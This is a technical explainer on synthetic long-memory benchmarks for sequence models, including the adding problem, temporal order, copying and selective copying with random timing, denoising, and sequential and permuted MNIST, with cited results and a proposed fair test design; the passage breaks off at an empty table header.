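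$$\text{memoryless baseline} = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.167$$

This baseline is the same at every sequence length, unlike the copying task's. A model that recovers one of the two values perfectly but has no information about the other gets an error of about 0.083.

This simpler form has no long minimum gap, because the second marker can fall anywhere in the second half, including right next to the answer. In the original form, neither value is ever close to the end. A model that remembers only the last 50 steps of a 200-step sequence will still have the second value in memory half the time, which brings its error down to 0.125. The short gaps may also teach the model to store any marked value, which it can then do for the first marker too.

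### The temporal order problem

The temporal order problem tests whether a network remembers which of two events came first. Each sequence has between 100 and 110 symbols, starting with E and ending with B, the cue to answer. The symbols in between are random letters from a, b, c and d, except at two positions, where the symbol is X or Y. One position is chosen at random between steps 10 and 20 and the other between steps 50 and 60. The network must identify which of four cases occurred: X then X, X then Y, Y then X, or Y then Y. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

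The harder version has three such symbols, at steps 10–20, 33–43 and 66–76, and so eight classes. The LSTM learned the two-symbol version after 31,390 training sequences on average and the three-symbol version after 571,100. It then misclassified one of 2,560 test sequences in the two-symbol version and two of 2,560 in the three-symbol version. The harder version took 18 times as much training even though the gap after its last informative symbol is shorter, at least 24 steps instead of 40. The network has to remember more symbols and their order.

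Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that one block of memory cells is typically enough for the easier version. The block stores the first X or Y, and when the second arrives, it changes its state based on what it already holds.

### Attention without recurrence

A model with no recurrent memory solves the adding problem, although random guessing does not. The network in Raffel and Ellis's *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems* (2015) processed each step separately, then computed its answer from a single average of all the steps, weighted by a simple form of attention. It therefore did not have to carry information from one step to the next.

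Raffel and Ellis's model reached perfect accuracy on both the adding and multiplication problems at sequence lengths from 50 to 10,000. It learned adding in one to three rounds of 100,000 training sequences at every length. When they replaced the learned weights with a plain average, the model still solved adding at every length, although it needed 17 rounds at 10,000. It solved multiplication at lengths up to 1,000, but was only 80.8 percent accurate at 10,000 after 100 rounds. When a single model had to handle lengths from 50 to 10,000, it reached 99.9 percent accuracy on adding with learned weights and 77.4 percent with the plain average.

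A plain average can work because the sum of the marked values does not depend on their order. The first layer can set every unmarked step to zero and pass the marked values through. The average is then their sum divided by the sequence length, so the output layer only has to scale it up. The same approach can handle products, since the product of two numbers can be computed from their sum and the sum of their squares.

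The learned weights can't isolate the marked steps, because the scores pass through a tanh before the softmax, which limits any step to about 7.4 times the weight of another. In a sequence of 10,000 steps, the two marked steps together get at most 0.15 percent of the total weight. The model must therefore still suppress the unmarked steps in its first layer, much as the model with a plain average does.

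On the temporal order problem, Raffel and Ellis's model could recognise X then X and Y then Y perfectly but could not distinguish X then Y from Y then X. A model that ignores order can reach at most 75 percent on the two-symbol version, which is three times chance level, because it has to guess on half of the sequences. On the three-symbol version, where it can use only the number of Xs, it can reach at most 50 percent.

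If a model can see the whole input when it answers, the adding problem tests whether it learns to use the marker, not whether it can remember. The problem does test memory in a recurrent model, which has to pick out two numbers as they appear and keep them accurate through hundreds of distractors. Even then, it requires little memory capacity, because a single running total is enough and the network never has to recall which value came first.

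### How researchers use these tasks now

The adding problem is still a regular test for recurrent networks. *ParaRNN* (2026) uses it at 100 and 500 steps and describes it as a standard benchmark. Dobson and Ragni ran it at 100 and 250 steps with the same networks they tried on the copying task. Only the network that shifts its content down by one slot per step solved it. The orthogonal network never beat the baseline of 0.167, and the standard recurrent network diverged.

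That standard network had 800 hidden units on the 100-step version. *SoftServe* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, solved a 100-step version with a standard network of 16 units and a tanh activation. The test error depended heavily on the algorithm: 0.0000066 with the best version of the paper's own method, 0.00015 with the Muon optimiser, and 0.01 with a simpler version of the paper's method. The network was large enough in every case, so the adding problem here measures how well training finds the solution, and a failure like the 800-unit network's is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

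Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, show the same dependence on training across 720 runs of LSTMs and GRUs. With conventional gate initialisation, an LSTM cell initially keeps about 73 percent of its content per step, or about 4 percent after ten steps. Chrono initialisation instead spreads the units' retention times across the whole length of the task. All 360 runs with chrono initialisation reached the target error within 5,000 training updates. On the adding problem at 200 steps, none of the five conventionally initialised LSTMs without added noise had done so, but all five succeeded when Kholodniak and Prokhorov extended training to 20,000 updates. Stopping at 5,000 would have made this LSTM seem unable to remember for 200 steps.

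Another test was a recall task in which one of eight symbols appears at the first step, followed by blanks and a query. Only three of the five conventional LSTMs solved it within 20,000 updates, even at 45 steps, although it looks easier than adding. Adding may have been easier to learn partly because its second marker often falls close to the answer, which gives the network something to learn from early in training, whereas every recall sequence has the full gap.

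Researchers have used the temporal order task to test alternatives to backpropagation through time. In *Can Local Representation Alignment RNNs Solve Temporal Tasks?*, Manchev and Garcia-Peraza-Herrera (2025) trained recurrent networks by giving each step its own local target. Earlier work had claimed that this kind of training avoids vanishing gradients, based on tests of networks with at most eight layers. On sequence tasks that included both versions of temporal order, the method got worse as sequences lengthened because its gradients vanished. Adding a term that keeps the training signal from shrinking improved the results considerably.

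Some recent tests are too short to show much about memory. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) presents the adding problem as a benchmark for long-term dependence but uses sequences of 20 steps, so every marked value is at most 19 steps from the end.

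## Why should the informative segment start at a random time?

A long gap is a weaker test of memory if its length is the same in every sequence. In the copying memory task, the ten symbols always fill steps 1 to 10, and a model must output each one exactly T + 10 steps later. It can exploit this regularity through at least three shortcuts, none of which would help it detect a spoken keyword that can occur anywhere in a recording.

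If the informative segment always starts at the same time, a network can learn when to store its input instead of learning to recognize the segment. A recurrent network usually starts every sequence from the same hidden state, and a run of identical blanks then changes that state in the same way each time. The state therefore works as a clock, and the gates can open for the first ten steps and close afterwards, whatever the inputs are. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) uses the copy-first-input task, in which the network receives a series of random numbers from one normal distribution and must output the first of them at the end. Only its position distinguishes that number from the filler, so a network that has solved the task stores whatever comes at step 1, and would still do so if the number that mattered came at step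 50.

A model can also tune its state to one fixed delay. The output layer may be unable to read the stored information for most of the gap, as long as it can read it at the step where the answer is needed.

Finally, a model can attach weights to fixed positions. A Transformer with a learned code for each position can learn a query that matches the codes of steps 1 to 10. A convolution, which weights each past input by how long ago it arrived, can put all its weight on inputs exactly T + 10 steps old. Neither has to recognise anything about the symbols themselves. An ordinary test set won't expose any of these shortcuts, because its sequences have the same timing as the training sequences.

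### The clock in the copying task

The linear network of rotating pairs that Henaff and colleagues worked out by hand for copying is a clear case of a state tuned to one delay. With d pairs, S symbols to copy and a delay of T, pair j turns at every step by the angle

$$\theta_j = \frac{2\pi\, l_j}{T+S}$$

where $l_j$ is a random whole number between 1 and T + S. Each symbol enters as a random pattern of length 1, and the output layer compares the state with the original pattern of every symbol. After m steps, a stored pattern matches its original to the degree

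$$\text{match}(m) = \sum_{j} w_j \cos(m\,\theta_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the share of the pattern's squared length that lies in pair j, so the shares add up to 1. When m equals T + S, every pair has made a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the match is 1. At other values of m the cosines are a random mixture of positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel. The match is then typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.09 with the 128 pairs that Henaff and colleagues used in their trials. When one symbol comes back into step, the other nine are out of step and add noise of about $\sqrt{9/128}$, or 0.27, against a signal of 1.

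Suppose the delimiter arrives three steps early. No pattern is aligned at the first three answer steps, so the network outputs noise. The first symbol appears at the fourth answer step, and every later symbol is also three places late. If the delimiter arrives three steps late, the first three symbols have already appeared while the output was still blank. Either way, the network does no better than chance on any of the ten answers.

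Changing the rotation speeds does not fix this. In any network with a fixed linear update, the influence of an old input on the current output depends only on its lag, the number of steps since it arrived. If the delay can take 100 values, the first symbol can have 100 different lags when its answer is due, and the network has to pass on inputs at all of them. The second symbol's lag is only one step shorter, so the network passes it on too, along with the rest. The output layer receives a blend of all ten symbols with no indication of their order. The delimiter doesn't help, because in a linear network it only adds its own fixed contribution to the state. Henaff and colleagues knew of no linear or simple recurrent solution whose size stays bounded as T grows. They could adapt their construction only by letting inputs multiply the state and adding extra variables, as many as the square of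 the state size, to track how far the rotation had gone.

Their experiments agree with this analysis. In the variable version of the task, the delimiter appeared at a random step among the T steps after the symbols, with T = 100. Although this delay was shorter than in the other experiments, none of the linear networks beat chance, not even the orthogonal one that had solved fixed-delay copying almost at once. The LSTM solved the task, but slowly. Henaff and colleagues call the result a classic example of how a detail in a synthetic benchmark can give one model an advantage that doesn't carry over to other tasks.

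The adding problem, whose markers fall at random steps, also reversed the ranking of their linear networks. One unit is enough to solve it:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \max(0,\; \text{value}_t + \text{marker}_t - 1)$$

In the adding task, unmarked values contribute nothing, marked values are added to a total, and the total stays unchanged for any number of steps. The identity-matrix network that had failed at fixed-delay copying learned adding efficiently, because its starting matrix leaves the state unchanged. The orthogonal network took a very long time to learn adding or failed. Henaff and colleagues gave the orthogonal network an extra output layer that uses the length of each rotating pair but not its angle. With this layer, the network solved fixed-delay copying and came close to solving adding, but it still failed when the copying delay varied.

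The variable task removes only one of the shortcuts. The symbols still occupy the first steps of every sequence, so a model can still use the time step alone to determine when to store them.

### Symbols at random positions

In *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units*, Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues (2017) tested networks on a denoise task, in which ten data symbols lie at random places in a 200-step sequence and a repeated "noise" symbol fills the rest. After a marker, the network must output the ten symbols in order. They also tested ordinary copying at a delay of 200, which a unitary network learned within hundreds of training iterations while the GRU and LSTM stayed at the baseline. On the denoise task, the GRU succeeded and the unitary network stayed at the baseline. Their own design, a GRU with an orthogonal recurrent matrix, solved both tasks.

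Jing and colleagues attribute the unitary network's failure to its inability to forget. Its rotations don't depend on the current state, so they can't cancel earlier ones. *Mamba* instead attributes the failure to the fixed update, and that explanation fits this task better. The noise is always the same symbol, so a network can give it an input weight of zero and have nothing to forget. But the spacing of the data symbols still differs from one sequence to the next.

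*Mamba* uses the same idea under the name selective copying. Two short sequences show the difficulty, with a dash for filler and a colon for the cue:

```
Input A:  3--7-2-:---
Input B:  -37---2:---
Output:   --------372
```

In A, the symbols 3, 7 and 2 arrive 8, 6 and 5 steps before their answers. In B, the lags are 7, 7 and 4. In ordinary copying all of them would be equal. A linear time-invariant model, meaning one with the same linear update at every step, computes its output as

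$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{t-s}\, x_s$$

so it has one weight K for each lag. Weights that let lags 8, 6 and 5 through still fail on A, because at the first answer step the 7 is 5 steps old and comes through together with the 3.

*Mamba* lets the update depend on the input. In the simplest case, with a single state variable, its recurrence becomes

$$g_t = \sigma(\text{linear function of } x_t), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

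where σ is the logistic sigmoid. If training brings $g_t$ close to 0 for filler, the state passes through the filler unchanged. In the full model the same job falls to Δ, the interval between samples that sets the decay rate in S4. S4 uses one value of Δ throughout a sequence, whereas Mamba computes a new one from each input. When Δ is near zero on every filler step, the state ages only when a data symbol arrives. The random spacing disappears, and as far as the state is concerned the symbols are neighbours.

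The experiment in *Mamba* used sequences of 4,096 steps with 16 symbols to remember. The vocabulary had 15 data symbols and one filler symbol, so guessing among the data symbols would be right about 7 percent of the time, and the whole segment carries about 63 bits. All models had two layers, and the rows of the table are different ways of wiring them together. The H3 and Mamba designs both include multiplicative gates that act within a single step. Hyena layers are long learned convolutions, and selective layers use an update that depends on the input.

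| Surrounding design | S4 layers | Hyena layers | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 18.3% | not tested | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

Gates that act within a step raise S4's score, but the model still falls far short of solving the task because these gates don't affect how the state moves from one step to the next. Replacing only the S4 layer with a selective one nearly solves the task, even without gates.

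Measurements inside other networks show the same mechanism. Jing and colleagues trained gated networks to count unmatched brackets among noise characters, and the update gates, which make the network keep its old state, peaked whenever the input was noise. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) builds the mechanism in explicitly. A learned salience signal stretches or compresses time for the memory, and the signal's running total measures how much time has passed for the memory. Its test interleaves ten informative and ten uninformative symbols in a sequence of only 30 steps, so it demonstrates selection rather than long memory. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that when each position is empty with a fixed probability, a state space model with suitable weights can copy the remaining symbols correctly with probability 1 − ε. The proof does not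 address whether training would find those weights.

### The denoising benchmark

In selective copying, a network can recognize the informative steps by their content, because the filler is always the same symbol. The denoising benchmark removes that clue. *Warming Up Recurrent Neural Networks to Maximise Reachable Multistability Greatly Improves Learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each of the T steps supplies two numbers. The first is a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is a marker that is 1 at five steps and 0 everywhere else. The network must output the five marked values in order during the last five steps.

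The five marked steps are chosen at random from steps 1 to T − N, so none falls in the last N steps. Because the answers come in the same order as the values, each value arrives at least N steps before its own answer. The experimenter can change this minimum gap without changing anything else about the task. A model without memory does best by always outputting 0, which gives an average squared error of 1 per value.

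As in the adding problem, only the marker distinguishes the informative values from the distractors. Because their positions are random, a model can't solve the task by storing inputs at fixed time steps, and because it must give the answers in order, it can't keep just a single running total.

Lambrechts and colleagues ran the benchmark with T = 200, with and without a minimal gap of 100. They compared ordinary networks with "warmed-up" ones, which they had first trained to have as many stable states as possible. The warmed-up networks always did better, but with the minimal gap the LSTM still had a considerable error after 50 passes through the training data. During ordinary training, GRUs began to improve only when the number of stable states they could reach began to rise. This fits the older argument that a network needs attractors to remember a fact despite noise.

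### Partial credit for short gaps

A random start has a side effect: some segments land close to the answer. Take sequences of 1,000 steps with a 50-step segment that belongs to one of ten classes, and let the model answer at the last step. The segment can start at any step from 1 to 951, which gives gaps from 950 down to 0. Suppose the model has a memory span of 200, so that it always answers correctly up to a gap of 200 and guesses beyond that. It recalls the segment in the 201 cases with gaps from 0 to 200, and guesses correctly in a tenth of the other 750:

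$$\frac{201}{951} + \frac{750}{951}\cdot\frac{1}{10} \approx 0.29$$

A score of 29 percent is well above the 10 percent chance level, yet the model fails at 80 percent of the possible gaps. If the experimenter requires a gap of at least 400 steps, the segment can start only at steps 1 to 551. Every gap then exceeds the model's span, and the same model scores 10 percent.

| Memory span (steps) | Score with any start from 1 to 951 | Score with a minimal gap of 400 |
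|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 29.0% | 10.0% |
| 399 | 47.9% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 57.4% | 26.5% |
| 800 | 85.8% | 75.5% |

Without a minimal gap, a model that fails at every gap of 400 steps or more can still score nearly 48 percent. The average score also doesn't show how a model fails. A model that gets 29 percent at every gap, perhaps because it recognises the segment poorly, has the same average as one that is perfect up to 200 steps and then forgets everything. Telling these models apart requires measuring accuracy at each gap.

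### Short gaps also help training

Short gaps change what a model learns as well as how it scores. Vecoven and colleagues used 400-step sequences in an earlier version of the denoising benchmark, in which the network outputs all five values at once. They trained and tested each network both without a minimal gap and with one of about 200 steps. Their bistable cells are gated units that can switch into a mode with two stable states. In one version each cell's memory depends only on its own past, and in the other the gates also take input from the rest of the layer. The table gives the mean squared error over three runs. Always outputting 0 would give an error of about 1.

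| Network | No minimal gap | Minimal gap of about 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.0001 | 1.06 |
| LSTM | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Bistable cells | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Bistable cells, gates connected across the layer | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |

The GRU and LSTM were nearly perfect on the easier set and useless on the harder one, even though every sequence in the harder set could also have appeared in the easier one. About 3 percent of the easier sequences have all five marked values in the first half. Even if those sequences had caused all the test error, their average error would be only about 0.003 for the GRU and 0.01 for the LSTM. The networks trained on the easier set could therefore carry values across 200 steps of noise. Training failed to produce such networks only when it had no short gaps to start from.

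The likely reason is the vanishing gradient. Short gaps give the network a usable training signal at first, as short sequences did on the latch and parity problems, and the rule it learns from them carries over to longer gaps.

Vecoven and colleagues tried to confirm this with a 600-step variant of the copy-first-input task, in which the number to remember appeared at a random step and all other inputs were 0. After training on this variant, the GRU had an error of 0.037 on sequences that required recall over the full 600 steps, compared with 0.99 after training on the original task. The LSTM's error was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.46 over three runs, which is about what two successes and one complete failure would give. However, the original task fills the gap with random numbers instead of zeros, so part of the improvement may come from the easier filler rather than the random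 timing.

*Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018) offers cleaner evidence, since its two copying tasks differ mainly in their delays. At fixed delays of 500 and 2,000 steps, an LSTM with chrono initialisation did far better than a standard LSTM. When the delay varied randomly up to 500 steps, both did well, and chrono initialisation did better only when the maximum was raised to 1,000. A random delay thus made copying easier for the standard LSTM, but it made copying impossible for the linear networks of Henaff and colleagues.

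A random start without a minimum gap is suitable for testing whether a trained network can hold information for a long time, while a minimum gap in the training data helps test whether the training procedure can discover a long dependence without help from short ones. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cared about the learning procedure, and their Task 2c already used gaps that had a minimum length but were otherwise unpredictable.

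### What random timing leaves untested

A segment at a random position can still be easy to recognise. If the filler is blank, a model only has to store every input that is not blank. In *KOSS*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added distractors to selective copying that resemble the symbols to remember but no longer matter. At an interference level of 50 percent, the existing models they tested, including selective state space models, fell below 20 percent accuracy, while their own model stayed above 79 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gate. Mamba computes its update from the current input alone, so it treats a distractor that looks like a symbol as a symbol, while the gate in their model also depends on what the state already contains. LSTM gates also use the hidden state, so recurrent models don't all have to fail in this way.

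Random timing doesn't test how much a model can store, because the symbols in selective copying take up about 63 bits however long the sequence is. For a Transformer whose window covers the whole sequence, random timing tests only whether the model can find the segment by content rather than by position.

### A fair test

For sequences of 1,000 steps with a 50-step segment and ten classes, a fair test could have the following settings.

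| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Start time | Any step from 1 to 551 with equal probability, with a new draw for every sequence |
| Minimal gap | 400 steps in all test data |
| Training data | One set with the minimal gap and one without it |
| Filler | Same range and variability as the segment, new for every sequence, with some distractors |
| Control | The same segment directly before the answer |
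| Score | Accuracy for each 50-step band of gaps |
| Memoryless baseline | 10 percent |
| Longer gaps | A second test set of 2,000-step sequences with gaps from 1,000 to 1,950 |

Using two training sets separates a model's ability to hold the information from its ability to learn how, which a single score would mix up. If a model passes after training on all gaps but fails after training with the minimum gap, it can hold the information but needs examples with short gaps to learn how. If it fails after both, the control shows whether it can recognise the segment at all.

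The filler should match the segment closely enough that loudness, brightness or a non-zero value doesn't reveal where the segment is. The model must still be able to identify the segment, either by its internal structure or by a marker like the one in the denoising benchmark. To check whether the filler carries information about the answer, the experimenter can train a model on only the last 400 steps of each sequence, which never contain any part of the segment. If the model reliably scores above 10 percent, the filler does carry such information.

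With 10,000 test sequences, each of the eleven bands holds about 900, so the standard error of a band's accuracy is at most 1.7 percentage points. This is small enough to show where accuracy starts to fall. For tasks that use cross-entropy, the average should cover only the answer steps, because the whole-sequence baseline for copying depends on the delay and has no single value when the delay is random.

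Testing on longer gaps shows whether the model learned a rule for storing the segment or only a solution for the gaps it has seen. *Mamba* demonstrates the difference on a related recall task, in which a model that has seen a pair such as "Harry Potter" must produce the second word when the first appears again. The paper trained six models on sequences of 256 steps and tested them on lengths up to 1,048,576. All six scored 100 percent at the training length. At 1,024 steps, the best of three Transformers dropped to 67.6 percent, and at 4,096 steps every model except Mamba scored below 15 percent. Mamba made no errors at any length.

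## Do pixel-by-pixel MNIST and permuted MNIST test memory?

Pixel-by-pixel MNIST and permuted MNIST, the two most familiar tests of long-term memory, meet few of the conditions of a fair test. Both use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, turned each 28 by 28 image into a sequence of 784 numbers by reading the pixels row by row from the top left corner to the bottom right. A recurrent network receives one pixel per step and has to name the digit after seeing the last pixel. Many papers call this pixel-by-pixel task sequential MNIST. For permuted MNIST, the same paper rearranged the pixels of every image in one fixed random order.

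Le and colleagues tested a new way to initialize a simple recurrent network. The network uses rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, and its recurrent matrix starts as the identity matrix. Every network they compared had 100 hidden units and trained for up to a million iterations, with settings chosen by a search. On the original pixel order, the new network misclassified 3 percent of the test images and the LSTM misclassified 34 percent. Ordinary recurrent networks with random starting weights and either tanh or rectified linear units failed. Shuffling the pixels made the task harder, but the new network still did better on shuffled pixels than the LSTM did on ordered ones. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that the new network's accuracy on permuted MNIST was close to 82 percent.

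Le and colleagues thought that a better-tuned LSTM might close the gap. Later in 2015, Arjovsky and colleagues trained an LSTM that reached 98.2 percent accuracy on the original pixel order, 32 points above the LSTM of Le and colleagues. Both LSTMs processed the same images in essentially the same format, so the difference must come from their size and training.

Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018) called pixel-by-pixel MNIST the most popular benchmark for long-term dependencies in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*. It was popular because nearly every machine learning researcher already had the data, the shuffled version takes one more line of code, and the score is a percentage, with chance at about 10%. The sequences were also long for the time. In the adding experiments of Le and colleagues, LSTMs had begun to struggle at about 150 steps.

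### Where the information lies

Both tasks are dense, so neither has a short informative segment surrounded by filler. A blank pixel can be as informative as an inked one, since an empty centre distinguishes a 0 from an 8.

Much of the evidence in an MNIST image is redundant. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) selected 96 of the 784 pixel positions and trained a standard classifier based on decision trees on those alone. It recognised 97.9 percent of the digits, compared with 98.0 percent using all the pixels. *Set Based Stochastic Subsampling* (2020) reached 89 percent with only 15 pixels per image. Its method chooses the pixels separately for each image, so the choice itself may reveal part of the answer, but the result still suggests that a classifier needs little of the image. A sequence model can therefore lose most of the input and still do well if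 it keeps a reasonable sample.

The timing barely varies either. MNIST digits are scaled to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred in a 28 by 28 frame, so the strokes of a 7 arrive at nearly the same steps in every image of a 7. Permuted MNIST reorders the pixels, but in the same way for every image. A model can therefore learn what to do at step 300 without recognising anything about the input there, a shortcut that a random start time removes.

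### The original order

The 20 by 20 box leaves about four blank rows, or 112 steps, at both the top and the bottom of the frame, so the ink falls mostly between steps 113 and 672. The exact number of blank rows varies because the centring follows the digit's centre of mass rather than its outline, but the gap between the last ink and the answer is usually around 100 steps.

The blank rows at the end of the images give pixel-by-pixel MNIST a modest minimal gap. In almost every image, a model that remembers only the last 50 steps sees nothing but blank pixels, so it can hardly do better than always guessing the most frequent digit, 1, which makes up 11.35 percent of the test images. A score far above this shows that the model carried some information across roughly 100 steps of the easiest possible filler. It may not have carried much, because once a network has worked out the digit from the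 strokes, it only has to remember one answer out of ten.

*Machine Learning on Sequential Data Using a Recurrent Weighted Average* (2017) makes the stronger claim that a network needs dependencies reaching to the middle of the sequence, and that it has formed them once it does better than guessing. But the middle is almost 400 steps from the answer, and a network could beat guessing using only the lowest strokes.

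The same order makes the strokes easy to recognise. Horizontal neighbours arrive one step apart and vertical neighbours 28 steps apart, so a filter that spans 59 consecutive steps covers a complete patch of three by three pixels and can detect edges and line endings. Trinh and colleagues compared an ordinary Transformer with a variant that adds convolutions, which combine nearby inputs, to each attention layer. The variant did better in the original order, with 99.3 percent accuracy against 98.9. It did slightly worse on permuted MNIST, where neighbouring steps are unrelated, with 97.6 percent against 97.9.

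### The permuted order

Shuffling destroys these local patterns. Two randomly chosen steps in a sequence of 784 are on average 262 steps apart, so neighbouring pixels that used to arrive one after the other now usually arrive hundreds of steps apart. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that this is why permuted MNIST demands more complicated memory than the original. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026) similarly says that correlations between nearby pixels can make the original task effectively shorter than its 784 steps.

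Shuffling also removes the blank stretch at the end. The last 200 steps of a shuffled image contain a random quarter of its pixels. On average they include 102 of the 400 positions in the digit's box, and about 24 of the 96 positions that sufficed for 97.9 percent accuracy. The last of those 96 positions typically comes about seven steps before the answer.

| | Original order | Permuted order |
|---|---|---|
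| Steps between the last informative pixel and the answer | about 100 | about 7 |
| Average distance between horizontal neighbours | 1 step | 262 steps |
| Average distance between vertical neighbours | 28 steps | 262 steps |
| Training signal left at the last informative pixel, at a factor of 0.9 per step | about 0.00003 | about 0.5 |

As the last row shows, a network with a factor of 0.9 gets practically no training signal from any ink in the original order. In the permuted order, it gets half of the signal from a useful pixel at the start of training and can improve from there.

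Researchers disagree about which task needs the longer memory, and the table shows why. *Decoupling Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks With Locally Computable Losses* (Mujika, Weissenberger and Steger, 2019) says it is the original order, because the most informative pixels lie in the middle of the sequence and the answer comes only at the end. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (Ohno and Kumagai, 2021) says it is permuted MNIST, because networks can classify most images in the original order using relatively short-term dependencies, while the permuted order forces them to use distant inputs. The first paper considers the gap between the informative pixels and the answer, while the second considers the distance between related pixels.

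Ohno and Kumagai's experiments fit this reading. They tested a leaky recurrent network, which keeps a fixed share of its state at every step, and a modified version whose memory fades more slowly. The modification lowered accuracy on the original pixel order from 94.6 to 92.4 percent and raised it on permuted MNIST from 90.7 to 91.7 percent. These differences are small, and each figure comes from the single best model in a search.

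Experiments that restrict the error signal during training give much larger effects. The network still reads all 784 pixels, but the signal travels back only part of the way. Trinh and colleagues cut it off after 300 steps for an LSTM with 128 cells. Mujika and colleagues used a network of two LSTMs, where the lower one reads every pixel and passes its state to the upper one every ten steps. In one version they cut the signal off after 166 steps, and in another they stopped the upper LSTM's signal from reaching the lower one. The table shows the accuracy with the full signal and then with the restricted one.

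| Network and restriction | Original order | Permuted order |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, signal from the last 300 steps only (Trinh and colleagues) | 98.3% → 11.3% | 89.4% → 88.8% |
| Two-level LSTM, signal from the last 166 steps only (Mujika and colleagues) | 98.9% → 89.4% | 96.8% → 95.5% |
| Two-level LSTM, no signal from upper to lower level (Mujika and colleagues) | 98.9% → 21.1% | 96.8% → 93.7% |

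Every restriction hurt the original order far more than the permuted one. The 11.3 percent in the first row is the accuracy a network gets by always answering 1. Trinh and colleagues explain that the truncated signal reaches mostly uninformative pixels near the end of the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because the last 300 steps usually include six or seven rows with ink. But it fits the small drop in accuracy on permuted MNIST, where the last 300 steps are as informative as any others.

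The LSTM could have held the information when the pixels came in their original order, too. When Trinh and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct a random stretch of earlier pixels, it reached 96.4 percent accuracy with the error signal still limited to 300 steps.

### What the last 200 pixels can do

Restricting the training signal shows how far back in the sequence the learning procedure has to reach. Removing the early pixels, as DiPietro and colleagues did with permuted MNIST, tests whether a trained network benefits from them at all.

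They compared the LSTM with their own design, the MIST network, which connects each state directly to the states 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on up to 128 steps earlier. Learned weights set how much each earlier state contributes. In an LSTM the training signal has to pass through 783 steps to get from the answer to the first pixel, while in a MIST network it can get there in ten jumps.

They tuned the networks carefully, which matters because the results of the two 2015 LSTMs were so far apart. They ran each configuration 50 times with random learning rates and starting weights, kept the five runs with the lowest error on 2,000 validation images, and averaged those runs' test errors. The networks in the upper part of the table have about 42,000 parameters each, and those in the lower part have more.

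| Network | Hidden units | Test error on permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 198 | 12.9% ± 0.8 |
| LSTM | 100 | 10.4% ± 0.7 |
| Clockwork network | 256 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
| MIST network | 139 | 5.5% ± 0.2 |
| Larger LSTM | 139 | 8.8% ± 0.6 |
| Largest LSTM | 512 | 7.6% ± 0.7 |
| Largest MIST network | 512 | 4.5% ± 0.1 |

DiPietro and colleagues trained the two networks with 512 units again on only the last 200 pixels. The LSTM did no worse, with an error of 7.4 percent, while the MIST network's error rose by 15 standard deviations to 6.0 percent.

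They also measured how the training signal depends on distance. For each step, they computed the size of the gradient of the final loss with respect to the hidden state at that step,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial\, l_{784}}{\partial\, h_{784-\tau}} \right\rVert$$

where $l_{784}$ is the loss at the last step and $\tau$ is the distance from it. They averaged this over 100 random images early in training. The MIST and clockwork networks, unlike the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, still receive a signal from far back.

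The two results support each other, because each answers a question the other leaves open. The unchanged LSTM error might only mean that the first 584 pixels are redundant once a network has seen the last 200. But they are not redundant, since the same pixels removed a quarter of the MIST network's remaining errors. The gradient curves come from early in training and might not describe the finished network. Ohno and Kumagai found this kind of change in an LSTM on the original pixel order, whose gradient fell exponentially with distance at the start of training but not after it. The last-200-pixels experiment shows that DiPietro and colleagues' trained LSTM did no better with the early pixels, whatever happened to its gradients later in training.

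The full-length LSTM may still have used some of the early pixels. The 200-pixel LSTM was a separate network and easier to train, so the difficulty of training over 784 steps could have cancelled out a small benefit from the early pixels. The result also does not apply to every LSTM. *Gated Recurrent Neural Networks with Weighted Time-Delay Feedback* (2022) lists 92.6 percent accuracy on permuted MNIST for one LSTM and 94.6 percent for another of the same size with chrono initialisation.

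The clockwork network's result is hard to explain if the score measures memory. The network divides its units into eight groups, and the slowest group updates only once in 128 steps. The training signal travels back easily through such a group, yet this network had the highest error in the table, above even the simple recurrent network. A likely reason is that the slowest group reads only about six pixels per image, so it has little information to retain. Reading many pixels helps on permuted MNIST, and a network with a short memory that reads them all can beat one with a long memory that skips most of them.

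The MIST network reached 94 percent accuracy from the last 200 pixels, so a score of 94 percent or lower on permuted MNIST isn't evidence of a memory span beyond 200 steps. A stronger classifier might get more out of the same 200 pixels, so the true threshold may be higher. All the permuted scores from 2015 are below 94 percent, including the unitary network's 91.4 percent, which Arjovsky and colleagues reported as the best result at the time.

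### Scores since 2015

Accuracy on MNIST with the pixels in their original order was high from the start and is now close to the maximum. Permuted MNIST has had more room for improvement. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), which introduced the state space model S5, collected scores from many earlier papers, and *LongSpike* (2026) adds a result for a network whose units communicate by all-or-nothing pulses.

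| Year | Model | Original order | Permuted order | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
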